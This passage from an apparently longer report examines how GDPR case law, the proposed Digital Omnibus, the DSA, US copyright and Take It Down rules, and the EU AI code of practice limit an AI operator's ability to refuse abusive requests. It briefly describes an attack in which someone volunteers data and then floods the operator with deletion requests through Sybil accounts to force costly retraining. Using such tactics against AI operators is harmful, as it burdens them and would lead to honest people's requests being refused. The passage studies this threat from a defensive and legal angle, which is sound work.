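Article 12 of the GDPR requires a company to make it easy for people to use their rights, including the right to deletion, and to handle their requests free of charge. If a person's requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive, the company may refuse to act or charge a reasonable fee based on its administrative costs, but it must prove that the requests meet that standard. A price that rose for everybody during an attack would break the requirement to handle requests free of charge. A computational puzzle that a person's browser solved unnoticed in a second might be lawful, but one that took 50 hours would not make the right easy to use.

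The EU's highest court has made "excessive" a hard standard to meet. The first ruling concerned an Austrian man who had sent the national data-protection authority 77 complaints about different companies in about 20 months. The authority refused to act on one of them, citing a nearly identical rule that covers complaints to regulators. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the number of complaints alone did not make them excessive, and that the authority had to show an abusive intention. The court's example was someone who floods an authority with complaints to paralyse it.

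The authority could not refuse one person's complaints on the grounds that they took staff away from everyone else's. The court reasoned that EU countries must give their regulators enough resources to handle all complaints. That reasoning does not apply directly to companies, because governments don't have to fund them. If complaints are excessive, the authority can either charge a fee or refuse them, but it must give reasons and its choice must be proportionate.

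In March 2026, the court ruled that even a first request to a company for personal data can be excessive if the company proves that the person made it only to create grounds for compensation. The press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) describes the case. A man in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked for a copy of his data 13 days later. The company refused, saying that he systematically made such requests to claim compensation, and he demanded at least €1,000. Relevant circumstances include whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon the request followed, and how they behaved. A record of similar requests and claims against other companies can also count.

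The slow-down attack on certified removal resembles this case. The attacker volunteers data to gain the right to have it deleted, then requests deletion soon after training. Article 12 applies the same test to deletion requests as to requests for copies, so an operator could argue that the attacker had created the conditions artificially. But the court was considering a man who wanted compensation, and it does not appear to have ruled on deletion requests meant to create work for a company.

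The main obstacle to refusing abusive requests is proving the abuse. According to the court's *Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026* (2026), a company can use this exception only in exceptional cases and must show abusive intention in light of all the circumstances. An attacker who spreads requests over Sybil accounts can make each request look like an ordinary person's first. An investigation that costs $10,000 and links 1,000 requests to one attacker adds $10 per request. If it links only 100, it adds $100 per request, and handling the requests would be cheaper unless they triggered retraining. A person wrongly refused can also claim compensation, but must prove actual harm and can't recover if their own conduct was the main cause of that harm.

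An operator that can't prove that a request is abusive may still avoid the most expensive remedy, because CNIL does not always insist on immediate retraining.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission wants to make refusals easier as part of a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a company could charge for or reject a request for a copy of personal data if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The company would still have to prove the abuse, but an explanatory passage would require proof only to a "reasonable level". The new wording targets requests for copies, so it might be of little help to an operator facing hostile deletion requests.

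These changes are not yet law. EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data, so the range of data people can ask about may not shrink.

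### Rules on false notices and complaints

Unlike the GDPR, Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices, and then to stop processing their notices for a reasonable time. When deciding whether to suspend someone, a platform considers the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, how serious the misuse is and, where it can tell, the person's intention. It can therefore act on a sender's record without first proving a motive. The share matters because a large publisher with 50 unfounded notices out of 10,000 is probably careless, while someone with 50 out of 50 is probably acting deliberately. As with curl's bans, however, a suspended sender can start again with a new account.

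US copyright law relies on lawsuits instead. Under section 512(f), someone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement must pay for the resulting harm, including legal fees. A company that receives a false notice can recover only the losses that resulted from relying on the claim when it removed the material. If its reviewers spent a day on the notice and correctly rejected it, the company cannot recover the cost of that day under this section. The section also excludes honest mistakes, so a sender whose software carelessly matched the wrong files may owe nothing. Defendants may also never appear in court, as happened in the fraudulent campaign against Google described earlier.

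The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic AI-made fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent. A platform that removes an image in good faith is protected even if the image turns out to be lawful, but one that misses the deadline risks action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. As with copyright notices, this encourages platforms to remove material without careful review.

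The EU code of practice covers the developers of general-purpose AI models most directly. Developers that sign its copyright chapter must name a contact and let rightsholders complain electronically if they break the chapter's commitments, for example by ignoring a website's instructions not to collect its content. Complaints must be precise and supported by evidence, which moves some of the work to the sender. The exception for repeat complaints covers only identical ones from the same rightsholder, so a hostile sender could get around it by changing the details. The code does not require developers to retrain a model whenever someone complains, so it gives attackers no direct way to force retraining.

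Most of these rules do not cover user feedback or ordinary fault reports, so an operator has more freedom to charge for them. It could ask for a $20 deposit with each report and return it if the report proved valid. A false report would then cost its sender $25 instead of $5, and the deposit would pay for the review. But if reviewers wrongly rejected one valid report in ten, honest senders would lose an average of $2 in deposits per valid report. Many honest senders would probably stop reporting, and the operator would learn of fewer real faults.

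### What honest people lose

Whether a fee deters someone depends on how much money they have and how much they care about the result. An attacker who expects to cause $50,000 of retraining will pay $20, but a nurse who isn't sure whether a chatbot will reveal her address again may not. The GDPR's rule that requests be handled free of charge protects people like her, but it also keeps hostile requests cheap.

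Identity checks deter Sybil accounts better than fees do, but they require a person whose address has been exposed to send an identity document to the company that exposed it. Article 12 allows a company to ask for more proof only if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. If a strict check turned away 5% of the 80 honest people a day in the earlier example, about 1,460 people a year would lose a legal right.

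Defenders of easy access also argue that requests expose wrongdoing. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, says the Commission's proposal would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing, discrimination and profiling. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) gives the example of Uber drivers, who requested their data to defend their rights as workers. A company might refuse such requests on the grounds that they serve a purpose other than data protection. Turki also reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

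In the case of the 77 complaints, the Court of Justice of the EU pointed out that a person may complain many times because many companies ignored valid requests, so a fixed limit could punish the victim for the companies' failures. A flood of requests to an AI operator may also have a legitimate cause. If 5,000 identically worded deletion requests arrived in one day, they might come from one attacker with 5,000 accounts, or from 5,000 people who had filled in a campaign group's template after a leak. Refusing them all might stop an attack, but it might also deny 5,000 people their rights. Before deciding, the operator could investigate the alleged leak once for all of them, which would take far less work than 5,000 separate reviews.
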